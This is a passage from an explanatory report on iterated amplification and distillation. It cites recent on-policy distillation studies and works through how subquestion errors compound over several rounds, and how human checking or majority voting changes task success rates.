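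*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) cites evidence that on-policy distillation is faster and more effective, but the method is not always reliable. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) notes that some studies trace failures to errors in the student's partial solutions and to unstable guidance from the teacher. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) finds that the student improves broadly only when it and the teacher come from the same original model. Iterated amplification should meet this condition, because copies of the student do most of the teacher's work. The teacher's answers should also be fairly similar to what the student would write. This may help, because *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) notes that training a model to imitate text very unlike its own can make it generalize worse and forget what it knew.

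These findings are about models that write out their working. A model that gives only a short answer has little partial work to correct, but its mistakes can still affect the questions it gets. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, H chooses the next subquestion after seeing X's earlier replies, so a wrong reply can lead to a subquestion that would never come up if X were always right. Because H's choices depended on X's replies, which changed throughout training, Christiano and colleagues kept updating the model that imitated H. X likewise needs practice on the questions that follow from its own mistakes.

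### Errors over several rounds

Suppose a distilled model answers 95% of new subquestions correctly, and a task requires ten correct answers. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About 60% of tasks succeed. To succeed on 95% of tasks, the model would have to get about 99.5% of subquestions right.

The calculation assumes that all ten subquestions are as hard as those in the test, that H combines the answers without error, and that one wrong answer ruins the task. If the subquestions are less familiar and accuracy falls to 90%, only 35% of tasks succeed. If H can tolerate one wrong answer in ten, the success rate at the original accuracy rises from 60% to 91%.

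The success rate also depends on whether errors are independent. With an average accuracy of 95%, it can range from 50%, if no task contains more than one error, to 95%, if the errors all fall on the same 5% of tasks.

Accuracy falls quickly over several rounds. Suppose the developers train a new model that reproduces the amplified procedure's answers exactly, including the errors, and so is right 60% of the time. If the next task needs ten independent correct answers from this model, the chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This drop is far larger than in the permutation experiments, where accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. A distilled model can also be more accurate than its training answers if their errors are random, because there is no pattern in them to learn, but it will learn any mistake the procedure makes every time.

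If H checks each subanswer, catches a share d of the wrong ones and replaces them with correct ones, then accuracy per subquestion becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × d

If H catches half the errors, this is 97.5%, and 78% of tasks succeed. If H catches 90% of them, it is 99.5%, and 95% of tasks succeed. Repeating the same check in every round would keep the success rate at about 95%. Rejecting some correct answers would only take extra time, as long as H replaced them with correct ones.

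H can check some answers without solving the whole problem. In Christiano and colleagues' shortest-path task, H asked X for the first point on the path and tested whether that point was directly connected to the start. But in later rounds each subanswer condenses more work, so such simple checks may be harder to find.

Asking the model several times is easier. If three attempts at each subquestion were independent, the majority would be right 99.3% of the time, and 93% of tasks would succeed. But a model often makes the same mistake on several attempts. Yu and colleagues took a vote among ten attempts at each mathematics problem, and 43% of the winning answers were wrong.
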